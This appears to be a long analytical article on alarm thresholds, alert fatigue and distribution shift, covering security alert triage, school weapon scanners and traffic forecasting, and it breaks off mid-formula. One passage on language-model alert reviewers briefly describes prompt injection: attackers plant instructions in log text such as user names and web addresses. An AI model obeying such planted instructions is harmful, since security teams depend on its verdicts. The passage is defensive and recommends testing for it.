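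The low-prevalence effect is also hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried several remedies, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also calls the effect stubborn.

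A security team could copy the bursts by planting test alarms, but reviewing them takes time. To raise the share of real-looking attacks in its queue from 1% to 10%, the invented company would have to plant about 100 a day. With room for only 1,000 reviews, its reviewers would then see about 9% fewer of the actual attacks. The planted alarms would be worthwhile only if they improved attention enough to outweigh that loss.

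### Suppressing alarms

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to write an exception for whatever keeps causing them, such as a backup program that resembles data theft. This works immediately and saves time. But writing an exception means predicting that the activity will remain harmless, and an intruder who takes over the backup program will raise no alarm. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions accumulate and persist in public collections of detection rules. An exception that made sense when it was written can therefore still hide activity after the network has changed.

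### Ranking alarms by risk

Another approach keeps all the alarms but puts the most suspicious first. Risk-based alerting, which is popular among users of the log-analysis product Splunk, adds up weak alarms about the same computer or user. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data may each be harmless, but together on one computer in one day they may indicate malware that is stealing files. Companies have reported large improvements, including an 80% reduction in alerts, but they were assessing their own projects.

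Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out the first systematic test. They gave each alarm five scores:

- the severity that the rule's author assigned to it
- the number of alarms on the same computer around the same time
- the number of different rules triggered there
- the rarity of that type of alarm
- the irregularity of its timing

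A weighted average of these scores determined the ranking. The researchers tested it on eight sets of alarms from five environments. To imitate use on an unfamiliar network, they set the weights for each dataset using only the other seven. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a random order:

| Ranking method | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Number of different rules within an hour | 0.87 | 0.53 |
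| All five scores, weights set on the same dataset | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| All five scores, weights set on the other datasets | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| The same, using only earlier alarms | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The combined ranking can do much better than severity alone. One dataset contained 44 alarms from an attack among 9,142 false ones. Staff who reviewed the top 10% of the list would see 43 of the 44 with the combined ranking and about 29 with severity alone.

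If the invented company could rank its alarms this well after the shift, its 1,000 reviews would include more than nine of the 9.5 flagged attacks, instead of 1.5. That comparison is too generous, since the 44 alarms came from a single simulated attack with many steps, and the method works largely because such an attack sets off many alarms close together. If an intruder triggers only one alarm, that alarm gets no extra points for quantity or variety.

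The last row of the table shows a more serious limitation. The main results count alarms both before and after the one being ranked, so with a one-hour window the final ranking is available only after half an hour. Using only earlier alarms reduces the mean AUC to 0.75, hardly better than severity alone, though Uetz and colleagues describe the loss as manageable. On the longest dataset, which covers 27 days, AUC falls from 1.00 to 0.60. The ranking is very good if a team can wait half an hour, but it may be of little benefit when ransomware has to be stopped within minutes.

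Only one of the eight datasets contains ordinary activity from a real company, and the researchers simulated the attack in it. On that dataset, the ranking had an AUC of 1.00 whether or not it used later alarms. The researchers did not test whether analysts who used the rankings felt less fatigued or caught more attacks.

### How a shift could affect the ranking

Risk-based alerting needs no training data if people set the weights by hand, but it still depends on attacks continuing to produce the patterns that raise the scores. Using weights from other datasets lowered the mean AUC from 0.97 to 0.92, a modest loss that suggests the combination carries over fairly well to new networks.

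Single scores transfer much less well between datasets. Ranking alarms by rarity gave an AUC of 0.99 on one dataset but 0.07 on another from the same simulated company. In the second dataset, nearly all the attack's alarms ranked below the false ones, probably because the attack produced thousands of alarms, which made its alarm types common.

Uetz and colleagues did not compare rankings before and after a change on the same network. A company-wide software installation could be especially troublesome because it might trigger several different rules on every computer within an hour, adding thousands of harmless alarms to the queue and placing them at the top.

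Attackers can also adapt by leaving long gaps between steps so that the alarms don't add up, or by setting off a noisy attack elsewhere as a distraction. Uetz and colleagues reply that a single step often triggers several rules at once, which makes the first tactic harder. They add that distractions work just as well against a team without risk-based alerting.

A displayed confidence score can also mislead reviewers if a shift has made it badly calibrated. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, report that misleading confidence displays increase missed attacks, but they simulated analysts instead of testing real ones. They assumed that analysts who saw such a display would act only on scores of at least 0.7, instead of 0.5. Raising a threshold cannot reduce missed attacks, so the direction of the result follows from the assumption.

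### Language models as reviewers

A language model can investigate each alarm, as a junior analyst would, instead of only ranking it. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) divides this work into steps. The model first receives a summary of the network logs and chooses which of four prepared database queries to run. It can also write one query itself, and it searches other logs for keywords. In a second call, the model summarises the evidence. In a third, it classifies the alarm as malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests one more round of investigation.

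The researchers tested this with four models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The models' verdicts were significantly more accurate with the structured process than without it. The process cost less than $10 per 100 runs, so investigating all 6,200 daily alarms at the invented company would cost under $620 a day.

But the test was very narrow. It used two half-hour periods from one simulated network, one with an attack and one without, and an invented alarm whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour". Running a model 100 times on the same logs shows how consistent its answers are, but not how well it would handle 100 different alarms. The four models were also small or old by late 2026 standards, so newer ones may do much better.

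There is still little field evidence on AI systems that screen security alerts. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of these systems, 20 of them on language models and other generative AI. Only a few of the studies included tests in working security centres, and some of that evidence came from vendors, including a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot.

Even a moderately accurate model could ease the shortage of review time. Suppose a model dismissed 95% of the invented company's false alarms after the shift and kept 95% of the real attacks. About 320 alarms a day would remain, nine of them real, and staff could review them all. But 97% of those alarms would still be false, so reviewers would have nearly as much reason to distrust them as before.

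Language models are also exposed to shift. A model that has learned which programs are normally harmless can misjudge a new one, and neither a model nor an analyst can account for an unannounced network change that nobody recorded. Language models also introduce a new weakness called prompt injection. Attackers control some of the text that ends up in logs, such as web addresses and user names, and can use it to plant instructions for the model. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing resistance to prompt injection before centres rely on such tools.

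Because attacks are rare, it is hard to notice when a triage model starts to fail. Suppose another shift causes the model to dismiss half of the real attacks, so that nearly five of the about 5,900 alarms it dismisses each day are real. If staff rechecked 100 dismissed alarms at random every day, they would find a missed attack only about once every 12 days. They could detect the failure faster by testing the model with simulated attacks, but only for the kinds of attack they thought to simulate.

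## The cost of a missed attack and the choice of alarm threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. If a company can put a price on each kind of error, a simple rule gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost. The rule assumes that somebody reviews every alarm. On that assumption, it seems to favour very sensitive detectors, because missed attacks are so expensive.

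### The cost-minimising rule

Let $p$ be the probability that an event is an attack, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm is a mistake only if the event is harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Staying silent is a mistake only if the event is an attack, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. The alarm is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$, which rearranges to

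$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a false alarm costs $50 of an analyst's time and a miss costs $500,000, the threshold is 50/500,050, or about 0.0001. The detector should flag anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack, although nearly all the alarms near that threshold will be false. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so $500 and $5 million would give the same threshold.

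Elkan derives a more general rule that also puts a price on correct decisions. If $C_{TN}$ is the cost of correctly ignoring a harmless event and $C_{TP}$ is the cost of an attack that the detector flags, the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{(C_{FP}-C_{TN})+(C_{FN}-C_{TP})}$$

Having an analyst investigate a real alarm also costs $50, but including this barely changes the threshold. $C_{TP}$ should also include the damage an attack does before anyone stops it, which can be large.

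All four costs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a well-known German credit dataset that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. Refusing either customer leaves the bank with the same amount of money, so both refusals should cost the same. A security team makes a similar mistake if it counts the whole cost of an incident when it misses an attack but counts no cost when it catches one halfway through.

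Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card payment example, a bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because this annoys the customer. With these values, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. By the same reasoning, a company could use a lower alarm threshold for the computers that run its factory than for the screen in its lobby.

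### Scores that no longer match probabilities

The rule applies to the true probability of an attack, but a detector compares its threshold with a score. Suppose a detector was calibrated when one event in 100,000 was an attack, and attacks then become ten times as common but look the same as before. By the label-shift correction described earlier, the odds of an attack at each score are now about ten times as high. An event with a score of 0.00002 now has a probability of about 0.0002 of being an attack. That is twice the 0.0001 needed to justify an alarm, but a detector with its threshold fixed at 0.0001 raises no alarm because the score is still below it.

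Laboratory training data can cause a much larger mismatch. If half of the training events were attacks and the detector moves to a network where one event in 100,000 is an attack, a score of 0.91 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.0001. Applying the threshold of 0.0001 directly to the scores would flag nearly everything.

A detector can also lose its calibration while the base rate stays the same. Suppose new office software produces harmless-looking events, of which only one in 100,000 is an attack, but the detector gives them scores slightly above 0.0001. Each of these alarms costs $50 to review and prevents an average loss of $5. If the detector were calibrated, 100,000 events with such scores would include about ten attacks instead of about one, so the company would need reliable labels for a huge number of events to notice the error.

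A developer can avoid relying on calibrated scores by trying several thresholds on labelled data and choosing the one with the lowest total cost. *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides from LMU, recommends this because the theoretical threshold isn't always best for an imperfect model. In its credit-data example, the best measured threshold for one model was far from the theoretical value of 0.75. But a threshold chosen this way suits the base rate and traffic in the labelled data, so a later shift can make it wrong too.

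Chowdhury and Tanvir tested a cost-based threshold on the laboratory dataset UNSW-NB15. They assumed that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09. Calibrating a random forest's scores and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to this value reduced missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 and increased false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007.

The change therefore caught more than four extra attacks for each extra false alarm. That ratio would be far lower on a working network, because attacks are so rare there. The comparison also changed the calibration and the threshold together, so it can't show how much each one helped. The simulated analysts also had no limit on how many alarms they could review.

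### The case for greater sensitivity

The usual argument for sensitive detectors depends on someone reviewing every extra alarm at the assumed cost of $50. If that happens, a company should accept many more false alarms to catch a few more intrusions, because a missed intrusion can cost thousands of times as much as a false alarm. If the reviewers are already busy all day, however, an extra alarm either goes unread or is read in place of another one.

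Take the invented company from the previous section, which has a million events a day, ten of them attacks, and staff who can review 1,000 alarms chosen at random. The table compares three settings of its detector, at $50 for each false alarm that staff review and $500,000 for each attack that nobody catches:

| Per day | Strict | Medium | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
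| False alarms | 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost if staff review every alarm | $1.01 million | $0.30 million | $0.25 million |
| Attacks caught with 1,000 reviews | 8.0 | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Cost with 1,000 reviews | $1.01 million | $0.34 million | $3.8 million |

The sensitive setting is the cheapest if staff can review everything it flags. If they can do only 1,000 reviews a day, it is the most expensive, at about 11 times the cost of the medium setting. It flags more attacks, but staff catch only a quarter of them.

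Once the queue is full, the number of attacks caught is the number of reviews multiplied by the precision of the alarms. Lowering the threshold usually reduces precision, so it catches fewer attacks. At the medium setting, about one alarm in 106 is real, so each displaced review loses about 1/106 of an attack, which is worth $4,700. Replacing the $50 in the rule with $4,700 raises the threshold from 0.0001 to about 0.009. Adding an event to a full queue therefore helps only if the event is at least about as likely to be an attack as the average alarm already there.

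This objection is weaker if staff review the highest scores first, because the extra alarms then go to the bottom of the list. Nobody reads them there, so they don't displace other alarms, but they don't help either. But a shift can put harmless alarms at the top, as in the earlier example of a company-wide software installation.

The company could also hire more reviewers. Reviewing every alarm at the sensitive setting would take about 3,000 more reviews a day and cost $150,000 a day. Compared with the medium setting and the current staff, this would catch about one more attack every two days, worth about $245,000 a day. The high cost of misses is therefore a good reason to hire people, but the company should lower the threshold only after they start work. Even then, the extra false alarms could cause alert fatigue, which the calculation leaves out.

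The capacity objection doesn't apply to automatic blocking, which needs no reviews, but each false positive can then cost far more than $50.

### Estimates for major attacks

Reliable cost estimates for real attacks are scarce. One source is Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that estimates the financial impact of major incidents. It estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost about £1.9 billion and harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. Wells (2025) calls it the most economically damaging cyber incident in British history and gives a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion.

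The Centre also assessed the April 2025 ransomware attack on the retailers M&S and Co-op, which it treated as one event. CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* reports the Centre's cost estimate as £270 million to £440 million. This and the Jaguar Land Rover assessment were the two that the Centre completed in 2025, according to RUSI's *Recording*. Jaguar Land Rover accounts for between 78% and 89% of the combined cost. Two events chosen for their size can't establish how costs are distributed among all attacks, though the split fits the common view that a few incidents cause most of the damage.

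New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,164 incident reports in the first three months of 2026, with direct financial losses of NZ$5.6 million, or about NZ$4,800 per report. Individuals lost NZ$5.2 million of the total, which leaves only about NZ$0.4 million reported by organisations. Losses rose 76% from the previous quarter, while reports rose only 3%. A few large cases could explain the increase in losses, though losses may also have risen more generally.

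Direct financial losses leave out much of the harm from an attack. The NCSC classified three of the incidents as highly significant because they affected thousands of New Zealanders and exposed sensitive data. The harm from that exposure may never be reported as a financial loss.

If costs are as uneven as these figures suggest, a company can't estimate the cost of a miss from its own experience. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 missed attacks cost $10,000 each and the other one costs $490 million. The average is about $500,000, and nearly all of it comes from the single disaster. After 200 missed attacks, a company has an 82% chance of never having seen a disaster. A company that hasn't seen one would put the cost of a miss at $10,000 and set its threshold at 0.5%, about 50 times too high. The opposite mistake is to use the disaster's cost for every miss, which would justify an alarm for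 almost any event.

These estimates also include losses to other organisations. The £1.9 billion is a cost to the British economy, and suppliers and dealers bore part of it. A company that counts only its own losses will choose a higher threshold than one that also counts its suppliers' losses.

### The part that earlier detection would save

The cost of a missed attack is only the damage that an alarm would have prevented. That depends on how soon staff would have acted on the alarm and how soon they discover the attack without it.

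Suppose an intrusion costs $20,000 if staff stop it on the first day, $100,000 if they stop it after two weeks, and $500,000 if the intruder shuts down the company's systems. A detector that catches the intrusion on the first day saves $480,000 if nobody else would have noticed it before the shutdown. If an administrator would have noticed it after two weeks anyway, the detector saves only $80,000. If each review costs $50, the alarm threshold is then about 0.0006, six times as high as in the original example.

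Most of the estimated total for Jaguar Land Rover comes from lost manufacturing output, BusinessCloud reports. The attack forced the company to shut down its IT systems and halt production at its main British plants. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's method adds up the costs of business interruption, incident response, rebuilding IT systems, supplier disruption and other items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*.

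An earlier alarm might have let the company isolate a few computers and keep its factories running, which could have saved most of the £1.9 billion. But the company might still have had to stop its systems to learn how far the intruder got. That could have led to much the same shutdown a few days sooner and saved very little. The full £1.9 billion would be the value of a better detector only if the alarm had prevented the entire loss.

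### Scanners at school entrances

Weapon screening in schools involves the same choice of threshold, and extra alarms leave students waiting for bag checks. The American company Evolv sells scanners that people walk through without emptying their pockets. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making false claims about how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

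According to the FTC, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab another student. School officials then made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, which Gizmodo reports was double the earlier rate. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the complaint as alleging that the scanners were unreliable at average settings, and that the settings that could detect weapons more reliably produced false positive rates of up to 50%.

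If the 50% is the share of students who set off a false alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to check 500 of them every morning. At 30 seconds per check and with half an hour for everyone to arrive, this would take at least eight staff, compared with about four at the earlier rate. A school that kept only four would have to make students late, check them more hastily or let some through unchecked. Hasty checks could reduce the benefit of the higher sensitivity.

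When Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to find more knives, it acknowledged that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. The FTC contrasted this with Evolv's advertising, which had promised to cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

False alarms were less common in a trial of Evolv's scanners on the New York subway. The EFF, a digital rights organisation, reports 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, or about 4%. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns, so roughly one alarm in 11 was correct. These counts don't include weapons the scanners missed, so they can't show whether the lower false alarm rate came with more missed weapons.

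### The gun at Antioch High School

Software from another company, Omnilert, searches the footage of ordinary security cameras for visible guns. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate, and the school's Omnilert system did not detect the gun. According to Musa in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, the school district said the shooter was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible to the cameras.

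If the gun never appeared in the footage, the system could not have detected it at any threshold. If it appeared but was too small or unclear to recognise, a lower threshold might have helped, but it would also have caused more false alarms about distant phones and umbrellas.

Omnilert also blames the district's choice of which cameras would run its software. According to WPLN, the company said the same camera did raise an alert when police officers drew their guns after the shooting. This is good evidence that the system was on and could recognise a gun there, but it doesn't show how well the system would detect a gun that was visible only briefly or in part. An injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. The district has since added the software to more cameras,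 which could help when a gun is out of view of the original ones.

However sensitive it is, a scanner at the main entrance cannot detect a weapon brought in through another door. Education Week (2026) describes a shooting in Dallas in which a classmate let the attacker into the school through a locked side door.

Even a correct alarm may come too late. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that attackers usually keep a gun hidden until shortly before they use it. Omnilert says its system starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a gun. If the first shots come sooner, the alarm can't prevent them, though it could still help people elsewhere in the building. The benefit of greater sensitivity is therefore limited to the harm that an earlier response would prevent, which may be much less than the full harm of a shooting.

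### The snack bag in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been eating Doritos. According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the system issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., and safety officials had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police handcuffed and searched the student, who said that they had pointed a gun at him (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*).

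A somewhat higher threshold would probably not have prevented the alert. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that four students who sued in November 2026 allege that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If that is correct, a threshold above 90% would have stopped this alert but could also have made the system miss real guns. The state's inspector general for education found that the position and movement of the student's hand and the reflective object he was holding had triggered the alert.

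Omnilert's system depends heavily on human review. Matthews reports that its monitoring process filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the schools required calling the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to about 400 alerts to the schools and fewer than four calls to the police. Some of the flagged objects that didn't require the police were replica weapons or deserved a closer look, so the software wasn't wrong about all of them.

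In the Kenwood case, Omnilert's staff forwarded the alert and the district's reviewers correctly cancelled it within two minutes, but the failure came after the cancellation. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector general found that enlarging the image on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation message, and recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts. Sending alerts to more people makes it less likely that everyone will overlook a real gun, but more likely that someone will act on a cancelled alert.

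The case also shows that false alarms can do serious harm, and that this harm can be as uneven as the harm from misses. Most of the thousands of alerts in Baltimore County took a little staff time, but this one led to armed officers handcuffing a teenager. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that another false alarm weeks later brought police to Parkville High School, where students had to move while officers searched the building.

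Suppose that one false alarm in 1,000 leads to an encounter that a school district considers as bad as a $500,000 loss. The average false alarm then costs $550 instead of $50. If a miss still costs $500,000, the cost-minimising threshold becomes 11 times as high. A more reliable way of cancelling alerts would reduce the cost of false alarms without making the detector less sensitive.

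## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

When the inputs to a load forecast look unusual, a grid operator needs to know whether the data have really changed, whether the forecasts have become less accurate, and what caused the change. Most monitoring tools compare new inputs with old ones, which shows only whether the data have changed. Checking accuracy requires comparing the forecasts with the actual load, and finding the cause usually requires knowledge of the sensors and software that produced the data.

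### Measuring the size of a shift

Let $F(x)$ be the share of readings in a sample that are at or below $x$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares:

$$D=\sup_x\left|F_{\text{old}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)\right|$$

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance that readings would have to move to turn one sample into the other. For two samples of equal size, one can sort both, pair the readings in order and average the absolute differences. The general formula is

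$$W_1=\int_0^1\left|F_{\text{old}}^{-1}(u)-F_{\text{new}}^{-1}(u)\right|du$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the reading that a share $u$ of the sample does not exceed.

Suppose a road sensor counts vehicles in five successive hours, and a very simple forecaster predicts each count by adding 10 to the previous one:

| | Counts | KS | Wasserstein-1 | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | – | – | 0 |
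| Every count rises by 10 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| Every count rises by 100 | 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Old counts in reverse order | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The rise of 100 gives the largest value on both measures but does not harm the forecaster. The reversal makes every forecast wrong, yet both measures are zero because they ignore the order of the readings.

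With enough data, a detector will also flag differences too small to matter. Khan and Sadaoui describe the KSWIN detector, which compares two windows of $n$ observations and signals a change when $D>\sqrt{-\ln(\alpha)/n}$, where $D$ is the largest gap between the windows' cumulative distributions and $\alpha$ is the significance level. At $\alpha=1\%$, the threshold is 0.21 for windows of 100 observations and 0.02 for windows of 10,000.

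### Nine shifts in Californian traffic

Even if these measures can't show whether a shift is harmful, they might still rank shifts by how much harm they do. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested this on two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, without training them further. Two of their three datasets contain traffic speeds recorded every five minutes in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The third contains vehicle counts recorded every 15 minutes in San Diego. Each forecast used a sensor's last 512 readings to predict the next 12.

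In each dataset, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group in a separate area. The last two columns show how much the average absolute error changed:

| Data | Shift | Wasserstein-1 | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| | Other area | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
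| Bay Area | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| | Other area | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego | Weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| | Other area | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

(Distances are in miles per hour or vehicles per 15 minutes, so they are comparable only within a dataset.)

Seven of the nine shifts did not increase either model's error. Off-peak hours had the largest distance in every dataset, and both models did better on them. San Diego weekends had the smallest distance in their dataset but raised Chronos-2's error by 29%. Those weekends were also the mildest San Diego shift by the KS statistic and the difference in means.

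Averaged over the two models, the rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.47 (p = 0.20). Nine shifts are too few to show that larger shifts do less harm, and some of the negative correlation arises because off-peak traffic is easier to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues measured each model's performance relative to a simple historical average, the correlation was 0.02, and San Diego weekends were still the worst case.

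Whether a shift counts as harmless also depends on how researchers measure error. Chronos-2's absolute error on San Diego's off-peak traffic fell by a third, but its relative error rose by 63% because there were fewer vehicles. The result for San Diego's other area changed sign when the researchers grouped the sensors differently. The weekend increase is more robust for Chronos-2, with a 95% interval of 13% to 45% when the researchers resampled days. For TimesFM, the interval was −2% to 20%, so the increase could be chance.

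### Why a change of level can be harmless

Both pretrained models rescale each window of past readings before forecasting. Let $x$ be the window, $m$ its mean and $s$ its standard deviation. The network $g$ receives the rescaled readings $z=(x-m)/s$, and the model then undoes the rescaling to get the forecast

$$f(x)=m+s\,g(z)$$

Now multiply every reading by a positive number $a$ and add $b$. The mean becomes $am+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $as$, so the rescaled window is

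$$\frac{(ax+b)-(am+b)}{as}=\frac{x-m}{s}=z$$

The network receives the same input as before and gives the same output. Undoing the rescaling gives

$$f(ax+b)=(am+b)+as\,g(z)=a\,\bigl(m+s\,g(z)\bigr)+b=a\,f(x)+b$$

If traffic is higher by $b$ in both the window and the period being forecast, the forecast and the outcome rise by the same amount, so the error stays the same. The Wasserstein-1 distance is $|b|$, which can be arbitrarily large. If traffic halves, the absolute error halves and the relative error does not change.

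Bishi and colleagues confirmed this on the released models. Doubling the readings doubled Chronos-2's forecasts exactly, and adding 1,000 to each reading changed its error by less than 1%, a change they attribute to rounding.

The proof applies only if the whole window is already at the new level. On the first morning of a lockdown, the window still shows the old level, so rescaling gives no protection.

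The proof also doesn't fully explain why the distances failed to predict harm. Bishi and colleagues still found a negative correlation with harm when they measured the distance on rescaled windows, which should have fixed the problem if changes of level and scale were the only cause. The measures probably also failed because they ignore the order of the readings, as in the reversed counts above.

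### The Saturday failure

Chronos-2's error in San Diego rose by 67% on Saturdays but only 2% on Sundays, probably because of the length of the window. The window covered 128 hours, so at noon on a Saturday it reached back only to early Monday and contained no earlier weekend day. By Sunday it included a Saturday. Bishi and colleagues tried windows of 24 and 48 hours, which did not solve the problem, but they report no test of a window long enough to include the previous Saturday.

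The researchers also tried test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to new inputs without waiting for outcomes. They added a small set of adjustable weights to Chronos-2, learned their starting values on weekday data, and updated them on each window before forecasting. Adaptation reduced the training loss on held-out weekdays by 13%, but it raised the average error on weekends from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles per 15 minutes. The method clearly failed, since the researchers had preregistered a prediction that it would remove at least a tenth of the extra error on weekends.

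Including weekends in the training data mattered much more. Graph WaveNet, a neural network trained on San Diego's own traffic, had a weekend error of 15.4 when trained on a random sample that included weekends, and 29.3 when trained on an equally large sample of weekdays only.

For the pretrained models, a simple rule worked better than adaptation. For weekdays and weekends separately, Bishi and colleagues chose whichever of Chronos-2, TimesFM and the historical average had done best on earlier days of that kind. They therefore used Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. This reduced the weekend error to 21.6 and the overall error to 20.5, compared with 21.7 overall for Chronos-2 alone. Graph WaveNet, trained on the full history, still did better at 18.5. The rule needs past outcomes from both kinds of day and a calendar that identifies them in advance, so it would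 not help with a shift that has never happened.

### Distances between whole datasets

Other evidence suggests that the distance between training and test data can predict error. Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, trained two forecasting models on one dataset at a time and tested them on 30 datasets. For training sets of traffic and electricity data, the correlation between distance and error was above 0.60.

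Bishi and colleagues suggest that differences in level and scale matter more between datasets than within one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues first rescaled all their data to lie between 0 and 1. They also used a different distance. They treated windows of 48 readings as draws from a multivariate normal distribution with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and calculated

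$$d^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\right)$$

This distance accounts for the order of readings. For the invented counts, where each sample is a single window and the covariance term is zero, it is 63 for the reversal instead of zero. But without rescaling it is 224 for the harmless rise of 100, so a larger distance still doesn't reliably mean more harm. Chen and colleagues also found a negative correlation for a model trained on hourly Uber pickups.

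The result could help a developer choose training data for a new task. It is weaker evidence that distance can identify harmful changes within one deployment, where the differences are subtler than those between, say, solar power and exchange rates.

The traffic study is limited to two forecasters and road sensors in one American state, and weekends return every week, unlike a structural break. But in *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with models that classify rows of a table. They set 15 shift detectors to raise false alarms on 5% of batches without a shift, then tested them on 14 shifts. In one test on income data, accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm every time.

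Their own detector, CALD, fine-tunes part of the model to contradict its original predictions on new data while staying correct on a few old labelled cases. If the model is easy to fine-tune this way, the new data are probably unlike the old. CALD correctly raised no alarm on the income data, but it nearly always raised one on hospital readmissions, even though accuracy there had risen by 2.3 points.

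Nguyen and colleagues explain why this kind of monitor can't perform perfectly. Under covariate shift, accuracy falls only if more of the cases are ones the model tends to get wrong. A monitor without new labels can't identify all of those cases, so it also reacts to harmless shifts. For example, if a bank gains many customers whom its model classifies perfectly, the inputs change a lot but accuracy rises.

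### Outcomes that come late or never

Comparing predictions with outcomes avoids this problem when outcomes are available. A grid operator knows today's load by tomorrow, but a factory may learn of a missed defect only when a customer complains. In payment data analysed in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), banks had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to ten days. Insurance claims can take months or years to resolve, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). A missed attack may never be labelled if nobody notices it.

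Labels also cover only selected cases. A security team that reviews only alarms can measure its detector's precision but not how many attacks the detector misses. If the detector stopped recognising one type of attack, the team would receive somewhat fewer alarms, and those could be as accurate as before.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that if a bank has no outcomes yet for the payments it approves automatically, no method can guarantee a low current error rate without assuming something about how the missing outcomes relate to the known ones. The bank's records are consistent with all of those payments being legitimate, but also with all of them being fraudulent. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the need for an assumption.

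Like Pfab and Rothering, Deng recommends checking a random sample of the cases that nobody would otherwise review. The bank automates a type of decision only if

$$\text{upper bound on the audited error rate} + L\times\text{average age of the audits}\;\leq\;\text{error limit}$$

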